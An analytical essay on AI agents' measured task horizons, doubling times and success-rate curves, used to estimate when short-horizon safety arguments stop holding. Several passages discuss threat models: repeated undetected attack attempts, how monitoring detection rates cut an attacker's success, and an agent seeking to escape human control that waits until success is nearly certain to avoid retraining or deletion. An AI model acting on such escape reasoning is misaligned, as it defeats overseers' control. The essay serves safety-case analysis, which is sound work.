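Growth in the measured horizon has shown little sign of slowing so far. The horizon still doubled about every four months from Opus 4.6 in February to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that compute, data or a shortage of algorithmic ideas would block progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

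A later slowdown would also come too late to delay the nearer thresholds. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours until the end of 2027, and every seven months after that, agents would still reach a work month in May 2027. They would reach a work year in December 2028 instead of July 2028.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain the recent gains differently from METR. According to Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, and how much AI contributed is still unclear. Their explanation conflicts with METR's 80% figure, but only partly with its finding on compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at one company, while "inputs" can also include staff, data and computing power for experiments.

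The disagreement matters because growth that depends on rising budgets weakens when budgets stop rising, while growth that depends on AI doing research can continue on a flat budget and may even be self-reinforcing. METR had better data, including evidence on when the speed-up began and which inputs changed, so its account of Anthropic's speed-up deserves somewhat more weight. The measured speed-up is smaller for the industry as a whole, and rising inputs could well explain most of it.

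Companies could also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose. Because nothing binds the companies to slow down, a safety case that relied on a slowdown would depend on competitors' restraint as well as on what agents are unable to do.

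### What a shrinking doubling time does to the dates

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, the next takes 0.9 × D, the one after that 0.81 × D, and so on. Adding up these terms gives the time for n doublings:

months = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

A work month is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026. If the first doubling takes four months, the formula gives 40 × (1 − 0.67), or 13.2 months, to reach it, compared with 15.2 months at a constant doubling time. A work year is 7.4 doublings away, which takes 21.6 months by the formula and 29.5 months at a constant doubling time. The table also includes the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

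| Each doubling takes | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | July 2027 | June 2029 |
| the same time | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 10% less than the last | March 2027 | November 2027 |

The projected date for reaching a work-month horizon moves by only two months in either direction, because few doublings remain before then for the change to affect. The date for a work-year horizon moves by eight months in one direction and eleven in the other. If doubling times keep shrinking, the last doubling before a work year takes about two months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029. A real horizon can't become infinite, so that curve must fail before then, though it can still be right up to a work year.

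The example may be too mild, because in it the doubling time starts to shrink only with Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled 9.4 times in just under 42 months, from 3.5 minutes on TH1.1 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Those two end points fit a constant doubling time of 4.4 months. They also fit a doubling time that shrank by 10% with each doubling, from 6.6 months for the first to about 2.7 for the latest. For Opus 4.5, the constant doubling time gives a horizon of about 9 hours and the shrinking one just under 5. METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours, so either could be right. Continuing from GPT-6 Astra, the horizon would reach a work year in October 2028 with the constant doubling time and in August 2027 with the shrinking one.

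Agents will probably pass the work-month threshold before anyone can tell from their horizons whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. In the milder example, the two curves reach GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours only about a week apart. When the curve with the shrinking doubling time reaches a work month, the other is half a doubling behind, while the interval around Opus 4.6's horizon alone spans more than three and a half doublings.

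## Which success rate matters for safety

Every expiry date so far uses the 50% time horizon, but the risk of catastrophe gives no particular reason to draw the line at 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains that METR uses 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. An agent near its 50% horizon passes many runs and fails many, so a modest number of tasks is enough. At 99%, only one run in a hundred would fail. METR says estimating that horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Broken tasks would also distort the estimate more, because no agent can reach 99% if one task in fifty has a faulty scorer.

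METR also publishes an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025, revised) reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled almost equally fast, every 204 days compared with 207. If the doubling times are equal, requiring 80% success delays the date when the safety argument expires by a fixed number of months, however far away the threshold is. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so estimates beyond 80% depend mostly on which curve one assumes.

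### Two formulas for other success rates

Ord's 2025 proposal was that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If h is the 50% horizon and t the human time of a task, the probability of success is

p = 0.5^(t/h)

and the horizon at any success rate p is

t = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

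where ln is the natural logarithm. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it, and the 10% horizon is 3.3 times as long.

A constant failure rate makes sense if a long task is a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them fails the whole. In Ord's example, an agent that gets through Monday's work half the time gets through both Monday's and Tuesday's only a quarter of the time. A constant rate also roughly matched the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes if the failure rate is constant, and METR measured 15 minutes.

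METR's logistic curve can also be solved for any success rate. In terms of the odds of success, the curve is

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here β is METR's slope on a different scale, equal to the earlier β divided by 0.693, so that β = 1 means the odds halve when the task length doubles. Solving for t gives the formula in METR's note on modelling assumptions:

t = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

At 80% success, (1 − p) ÷ p is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon times 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve shallower and the gap between the two horizons wider.

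The two formulas can give very different 80% horizons for the same model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original task set. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. The measured horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.4 doublings, which takes about 14 months at a doubling time of four months. With a constant failure rate, the gap would be 1.6 doublings, or six and a half months.

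With a β of 0.58, the logistic curve can reproduce the measured gap. At a 99% success rate, it gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while the constant failure rate gives a little over four minutes. These horizons, neither of which was measured, differ by more than five doublings, or 21 months.

It would be strange if a model could do half of all five-hour tasks but couldn't be trusted with eight seconds of work, and there is some evidence that the fitted curve exaggerated this gap. A regularization mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026, had lowered every model's 80% horizon. The logistic curve is also very sensitive to odd failures on trivial tasks. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

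In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data with his own code. For Opus 4.5, his slopes imply an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon on the original task set, and between a fifth and a sixth as long on TH1.1. He used only tasks with at least two runs, so his figures aren't directly comparable with METR's. Even so, much of the 14-month gap probably comes from how METR fitted the curve at the time.

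### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the constant failure rate by fitting a curve that allows the rate to change, the Weibull curve from the statistics of survival. It can be written as

p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI he tested, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37.

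This changed Ord's mind. In February, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but κ was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced him. If he is right, agents do better than his first formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon rather than 0.32 times, and the 10% horizon is 7.4 times the 50% horizon rather than 3.3 times.

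The data don't establish whether the Weibull curve or METR's logistic curve is more accurate. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven language models, and that the two nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one, a difference of more than four doublings. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take over 10,000 tasks, far more than METR's 228.

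In a 2025 footnote, Ord mentioned a more basic problem with concluding from these curves that agents fail less as they go on. A horizon curve averages over different tasks, and some are harder per hour than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours. A single constant rate with that horizon would give a success rate of 2.5% on 16-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier kind. The average therefore makes the failure rate appear to fall during a task, even though it stays constant in each one.

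Zhao proved a general version of this. Any logistic horizon curve with a β of 1 or less can come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, provided the rates differ between tasks, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works. β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of nine of the ten strongest models on TH1.1 in Zhao's fits. METR therefore could not use such a curve, however precisely measured, to show that agents' failure rates fall as they work through a task.

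Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at an hour of work as once at two hours of the same work. The task length at which two runs have a 50% chance of both succeeding should then be exactly half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour is easier than a fresh first hour, so that length should be less than half the horizon. If the rate rises, it should be more than half.

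Zhao estimated gaps of 0.24 to 0.74 doublings for the strongest models, which suggests a rising failure rate, if anything. In his main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely above one. But the result depends on which tasks he included. On TH1.1, the intervals of nine of the ten strongest models were entirely below one when he used all the tasks, and none were when he used only tasks with measured human times. Even a gap reliably below one could mean either that errors accumulate during a task or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. To tell which, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

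Mittal (2026) did something close to this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, using small artificial tasks such as following a hidden chain of links for a set number of steps. In long runs, the average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising failure rate, but the average would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed the same. The agents rarely recovered from a first mistake, so the later steps include many runs that had already gone wrong. The nine models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old or small by late 2026.

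This leaves Ord's revised explanation unsupported, but his warning that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain still stands. The date when short horizons stop being a safety argument depends on how success varies with length across tasks, regardless of what happens within each task, and that relationship differs among the three curves.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

An 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks differ in difficulty. It could mean the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty, or at a task drawn at random. These lengths are the same for a 50% horizon but differ at 80%, because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones can raise it.

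Jonas Moss estimated in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizon is about ten times longer on an average task than on a random one. The gap was larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 21 minutes on an average task and less than one minute on a random task. On a straight-line trend, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delayed Moss's central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon by 5 months for an average task and 25 months for a random one.

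METR staff disputed this in the comments. Moss had first assumed that METR's published figure was for a task of average difficulty, which would make it about ten times too long for a random task. The staff replied that METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so its figure is already closer to that for a random task, and Moss conceded that the assumption was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the human times for differences in task difficulty, because many of those times are guesses.

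METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for the strongest model in Moss's main data. Moss estimated about 110 minutes for an average task and about 5 minutes for a random one. If the statistician's doubling applied to that model, the estimates for a random task would range from 5 minutes to nearly an hour and a half. That range spans about four doublings, which would shift the expiry date by about 16 months. Moss is right that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty, but the tenfold figure shouldn't be used to correct METR's estimate.

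### One success may be enough

Marcus objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar, and that a graph built on it doesn't address reliable performance. This is a fair point about products. A reader of his essay added that an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to a programmer who checks the results and throws away the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends its output straight to customers.

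A safety argument has to meet a different standard, because being unreliable at a dangerous project is not the same as being unable to complete it. An attacker who can try again is in the same position as the programmer who keeps the successes and discards the rest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

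At a success rate of 10%, an attacker has a 52% chance of at least one success in seven attempts and a 90% chance in 22. If nobody notices the failures, the attacker loses only the computing power they used. The 10% horizon can therefore be the relevant one. In that case the safety argument stops holding earlier, because the 10% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon.

The 10% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon, but it is much less clear how much longer. For Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 10% horizon of 40 hours. A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives 89 hours. A logistic curve with 1/β = 1.2, about the middle of Zhao's estimates for the ten strongest models on TH1.1, gives 168 hours, or one work month. Zhao's estimate for Opus 4.6 itself, 1.65, gives 450 hours. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so nobody can check these numbers against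 results.

For a given 50% horizon, a shallower success curve means that an agent is less reliable on short tasks and more likely to complete very long ones. The same shallow slope that shortens the 80% and 99% horizons, which some people cite as reassurance, lengthens the 10% horizon. If the slope is shallow only because the agent blunders on trivial tasks, both effects are smaller. METR's refit without those blunders implies a 10% horizon of just under 100 hours for Opus 4.6.

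Even 10% is lenient for a safety case, since Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example threshold. If an agent were certain to make exactly one attempt and only its lack of ability could prevent success, the relevant measure would be its 0.1% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that horizon is 120 hours assuming a constant failure rate, but about 24 years of work assuming a logistic slope of 1.2, a range too wide to be useful for planning. To meet the 0.1% threshold, a developer also needs evidence that agents rarely attempt such tasks or that safeguards would stop them.

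### Why more attempts help less than expected

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but Nguyen and Fithian found that runs of the same task have the same outcome far more often than independent runs would. For example, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never completed another third.

Suppose an agent always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%, and ten independent attempts at each task would raise that only to 67%, because extra attempts don't help with tasks it never completes. If it had an even chance on every task, ten attempts would be enough to complete 99.9% of them. The difference could be larger at the 10% horizon. An agent with a 10% chance on every task of that length would complete 90% of them if it had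 22 attempts at each. With the same number of attempts, an agent that always completes one task in ten and never completes the others would still complete only 10%.

Data on runs that must all succeed agree with this. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría (2026), who found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would be four times shorter.

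An attacker can get around part of this limit. METR repeats its runs with the same instructions and scaffold (the software around the model), but an attacker whose first attempts fail can reword the request, give a hint or change the scaffold. Plain repetition also works on some tasks. If Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 on AISI's simulated corporate network reflect its true rate, and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. An attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular target can also move on to another, which is a new task.

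The agreement between runs gives less reason to worry about retries, but it doesn't make the first attempt any safer. If an agent completes 10% of month-long tasks because it can do one in ten of them nearly every time, the short-horizon argument already fails for that tenth, whatever success rate is used. Premise 1 covers every route to a catastrophe, so the route easiest for an AI matters more than the average one. A red team's proxy tasks might identify that route, but an average over software tasks can't.

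### When a failed attempt is noticed

Retries are possible only if failures go unnoticed or unpunished. Suppose that a failed attempt is discovered with probability d, and that discovery ends the whole campaign. An attacker who keeps trying until success or discovery then succeeds with a total probability of

p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

If p is 10% and defenders discover one failure in twenty, the attacker succeeds 69% of the time. If they discover half of all failures, the figure is 18%, and if they discover every one, it is 10%. Monitoring thus takes away the advantage of retries, but it does nothing about success on the first attempt. (The formula treats attempts as independent, so it somewhat overstates the attacker's chances when discovery is rare.)

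A much higher success rate matters when the attacker has a lot to lose by failing. An agent that wanted to escape human control would have reason to wait until it was nearly certain to succeed if it expected its developer to retrain or delete it after one failed attempt. A high success rate also matters when any mistake would end the project, as could be the case in rogue replication. For threats like these, the 80% or even the 99% horizon may be the right one to use, in which case the safety argument from short horizons holds for longer.

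But a developer who relies on the later date assumes that the agent won't gamble. A careless or confused agent, or a person who risks only someone else's account, may attempt something with a 10% chance of success. The later date also depends on somebody noticing the failures, so it belongs to a control argument, and the developer has to show that its monitoring works.

High reliability matters more directly for automating AI research, because one successful run doesn't replace a research department. Kokotajlo's threshold already assumes 80% success. A developer therefore can't use one success rate for its whole safety case. It needs to measure task horizons at a success rate of 10% or less for attacks that can be repeated without being noticed, and at 80% or more for the replacement of human researchers.

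### Expiry dates by success rate

The dates below use the same assumptions as the middle of the earlier table: Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a required horizon of one work month and a doubling time of four months. Changing the success rate changes how many doublings are needed. With a constant failure rate, for example, the 80% horizon is 1.6 doublings below the 50% horizon, so agents reach the work month at 80% success six and a half months later than at 50%. If the required horizon is a work week, every date is about eight months earlier, and if it is a work year, about 14 months later.

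The logistic column uses the typical slope (1/β = 1.2) instead of the slope for Opus 4.6. METR found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. With Zhao's slope for Opus 4.6, the 80% date would move to June 2028 and the 99% date to January 2031.

Raising the success rate from 10% to 80% moves the date by 13 to 25 months, depending on the curve, so the choice of success rate can matter as much as the choice of required horizon. All three dates at 10% have already passed. For tasks like METR's, a developer that needs agents to fail at month-long work nine times out of ten should assume it no longer has a short-episode argument. The dates at 99% are nearly a year and a half apart and rest on no direct measurement, so they are too uncertain to justify delaying safeguards.

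| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) | Logistic curve (1/β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | October 2026 | May 2026 | February 2026 |
| 50% | May 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| 80% | November 2027 | April 2028 | February 2028 |
| 99% | May 2029 | October 2030 | January 2030 |

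## Messier real-world work

The dates so far are also based on the assumption that a month of work towards a catastrophe is about as hard for an agent as a month-long test task. Real work is usually messier. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people, that it may be unclear at first what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. If messiness makes agents fail on shorter projects than they do in tests, the short-episode argument holds for longer than METR's horizons suggest, at least against catastrophes that require messy work.

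### What the test tasks leave out

Witkin quotes METR's list of five systematic differences between its 2025 tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the solution and leaves less room for open-ended goals and value judgements. No task involves other agents, whether as partners or rivals. Few tasks require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and very few penalise a single mistake. The environment also tends to stay the same unless the agent changes it, whereas in a real company a colleague may rewrite much of the code.

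In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR gave each of its longer tasks a "messiness" score based on 16 factors, such as whether the task was novel, limited the agent's resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on those with higher scores. Witkin adds that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure also depends on how long those tasks were, so it doesn't isolate the effect of messiness. It also describes models from early 2025 and before, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour.

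The date when short task horizons stop being a safety argument depends more on how fast agents improve at messy work than on how well they do it now. METR found similar trends in the messier and less messy halves of its tasks, and no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off. If that holds generally, messiness delays the date by a fixed number of months. But METR designed these experiments to detect large differences, and it says they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Even the messier half contained only tasks that a program could score, so the comparison covers only the tidier end of real work.

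### Work that needs judgement

Kinniment and colleagues went further in November 2026 by including tasks that call for judgement and bear on automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

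A score of zero is good evidence that models are weak at designing evaluations, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving, because a model could come much closer to a useful design and still score zero. A developer that relied on this weakness would get little warning before it disappeared, whereas a success rate that climbs from 5% to 10% to 20% can at least be projected.

The human lead in judgement shows signs of shrinking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well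 only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are recollections from a few employees, and some of their colleagues complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking.

Novelty can make work hard for agents even when the result is easy to score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR had six models try to improve on an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise.

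METR estimated that people need roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, mostly spent on ideas that don't work. By that estimate, the two better models did what would take a person two or three working days, though METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. At METR's assumed wage, spending the full $10,000 on people would have gained about 4%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. Part of a model's measured gain can therefore come from changes that a project's maintainers wouldn't want.

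Test scores are also a poor guide to how much time agents save. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) summarises two METR studies of time savings. In the early-2025 trial, AI tools slowed developers down by 19%. The 16 participants were working in code they knew well and had expected to be faster. A later study with newer agents gave results consistent with a speed-up, but METR couldn't estimate its size because of who chose to take part and because the time measurements were unreliable.

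### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies now publish data on how often agents succeed at their researchers' real tasks. At OpenAI, the success rate doubled between March and October 2026 on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and rose even faster on tasks that take four to eight hours.

OpenAI said in its September report that it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task lengths were estimates of how long a human would take, rather than timings of people doing the tasks. OpenAI updated the method in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the new figures count tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

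These choices bias the results in different directions. Tasks with an uncertain outcome are probably messier than average, so leaving them out makes agents look better at messy work than they are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

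On the other hand, a researcher who steps in at the first sign of trouble may interrupt an agent that would have recovered. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A criminal directing an agent can also intervene, so a success rate that includes successes with human intervention would be more relevant to misuse by people than the November rate.

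The growth figures are uncertain for another reason. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned to delegate the tasks agents are good at, agents would succeed more often without becoming more capable. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before. If those tasks are harder than others of the same estimated length, the published rates understate the improvement.

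Success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. OpenAI didn't adjust these rates for task length, so they may differ partly because monitoring tasks are shorter. The low rate for writing code is still striking, because coding is the kind of work on which agents do best in tests. New code for a large system has to fit what is already there, which a self-contained programming exercise doesn't require.

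### Naam's case that the benchmarks mislead

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The same companies' model scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), converted into METR horizons, would imply roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress, overestimated the length of real tasks agents could complete by more than a factor of 100.

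The 16-minute figure is already adjusted in the agents' favour. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because some failures may come from ambiguous or unsolvable requests, or from faults in the agents' tools. This correction is sensible because even a few such failures make a high success rate much harder to reach. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

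The nine-hour figure is weaker than the 16-minute one because it is projected from ECI scores, and that conversion overestimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, or 3.9 doublings instead of five.

Another part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR had contractors and the regular maintainers of its own software fix the same problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Measured by the contractors' times, agents did about as well on these tasks as METR's benchmark predicted. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, its two-hour tasks might take an outsider 10 to 36 hours. Dividing Naam's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7, or roughly one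 to three doublings. Naam mentions a possible difference of up to tenfold and rightly notes that it would not close the whole gap. But it isn't clear whose speed the classifier's estimates are based on, so we don't know how much of the gap remains.

An attacker who has broken into an unfamiliar network is in the same position as a contractor, so METR's times are the better match, and the part of the gap due to units adds no safety. That part matters only if the required horizon was estimated for someone who knows the target. A task that takes that person a month might take an outsider 5 to 18 months, which would delay the expiry date by 9 to 17 months at a four-month doubling time.

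### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He says the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth.

OpenAI's two groups of tasks allow a rough check. The calculation is simple arithmetic on the four published percentages and was not done by OpenAI or Naam. It uses the geometric midpoint of each group's range as its task length, which gives 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and twice that, 5.7 hours, for the longer ones. Converting each success rate into log-odds then gives two points for each month on the kind of curve METR uses.

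| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at 2.8 hours | −1.21 (23%) | −0.16 (46%) |
| Log-odds at 5.7 hours | −1.90 (13%) | −0.62 (35%) |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 10% horizon | 7.6 hours | 61 hours |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The simplest way to estimate growth is to assume the curve was equally steep in both months, with the average slope of 0.58. Over the seven months, log-odds rose by 1.05 on the shorter tasks and 1.28 on the longer ones. Dividing by 0.58 gives 1.8 and 2.2 doublings, or one every three to four months, which is as fast as on METR's tests.

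If the curve became shallower, as the table suggests, how fast the horizon grew depends on the success rate at which it is measured. The 10% horizon doubled about every 2.3 months and the 50% horizon every five months. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, a rate of one doubling in about 19 months. On this reading, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so Naam's slow growth at 80% and fast growth near 50% can both be correct.

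The 50% figure is the most reliable of the three because it lies close to the success rates measured in October. The other two require extending the curve far beyond the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still have doubled about every five months. But the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and would have doubled in under eight months instead of 19, and the 10% horizon would be 37 hours instead of 61. The table's 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards.

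At 50% success, the gap between OpenAI's figures and METR's tests is smaller than Naam's factor of 33 and has grown little since March. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tests is 18 times OpenAI's figure of 2 hours 13 minutes. In March, the strongest measured model was Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, or 14 times OpenAI's figure of 51 minutes. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's researchers use their own company's models, and the difference between 14 and 18 is well within the margin of error.

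### Whether the benchmark measures real work at all

Witkin objects more strongly than Naam. Naam accepts that METR may measure success on its benchmark correctly, but Witkin finds it hard to name anything of substance we can learn from the benchmark. He thinks METR should have used the result for the messier half of the tasks as its headline, because METR itself acknowledges that these tasks are closer to real work.

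He also suspects that models had seen many of the tasks before. METR acknowledges that solutions to about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of its original collections, are public. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of similar HCAST tasks in the time-horizon study. Of those, eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public but whose solutions were not. A model that remembers a solution may pass a task without being able to do that kind of work.

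His remaining point is that METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, which would inflate the human times and hence the horizons. But METR also paid bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing successfully and quickly, which would have the opposite effect. Even if the net effect doubled every human time, it would inflate the horizons by only one doubling, or four months of progress at the usual rate.

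METR's 2025 paper addresses part of this concern. Besides the similar trends on cleaner and messier tasks and the results on its own software, METR found exponential growth in task horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark built from problems in open-source projects. The doubling time was even shorter on that benchmark, though METR suspects this is partly because people underestimated how long the easier problems take. These checks are better evidence that horizons are growing exponentially than of how long they are. They also don't fully rule out memorised solutions, since problems in open-source projects are public too.

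OpenAI's data are better evidence against Witkin's claim, because they come from daily work that METR didn't choose. Success fell with task length in both months, which wouldn't have to happen if length meant nothing outside the benchmark. The average slope of 0.58 is close to the typical slope for the strongest models on METR's tests. The rise since March is also hard to attribute to public solutions, because the tasks came up in the company's own research. However, an AI estimated the lengths, and it may have called a task long partly because it looked hard for an agent.

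Witkin is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a typical week of office work. But the benchmark's estimates of the effect of task length, and perhaps of the pace of improvement, seem about right. Error in the horizon's level can make a date calculated from the benchmark wrong by a year or two, which is serious but still leaves a usable estimate.

### Dates for real work

If the gap stays constant, Naam's factor of 33 delays every threshold by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. That moves the central date for a work month from May 2027 to January 2029. His factor of 41 for Google adds just over a month to the delay. If agents improve more slowly on real work than on tests, the delay is longer for a work year than for a work week.

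The table below starts from the horizons at OpenAI in October 2026. The row for 10% and the two rows for 50% use the arithmetic above, while the rows for 80% start from Naam's 16 minutes. If the October rate for the longer tasks was 33%, the doubling time at 80% is roughly eight months.

| Success rate on real work | Doubling time | Work week (40 hours) | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
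|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | already passed | April 2027 | June 2028 |
| 50% | 3.5 months | January 2028 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| 50% | 5 months | July 2028 | May 2029 | November 2030 |
| 80% | 4 months | March 2029 | November 2029 | January 2031 |
| 80% | 8 months | August 2031 | December 2032 | May 2035 |

Agents reach 50% success on tasks one work month long 15 to 24 months later than in the central benchmark projection. A developer shouldn't treat all of this substantial delay as extra time, because some of it may only reflect the difference in speed between insiders and contractors.

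The 10% row matters most for attacks that can be repeated, but it is the least certain because it extrapolates the curve to 61 hours, and OpenAI's tasks were no longer than eight hours.

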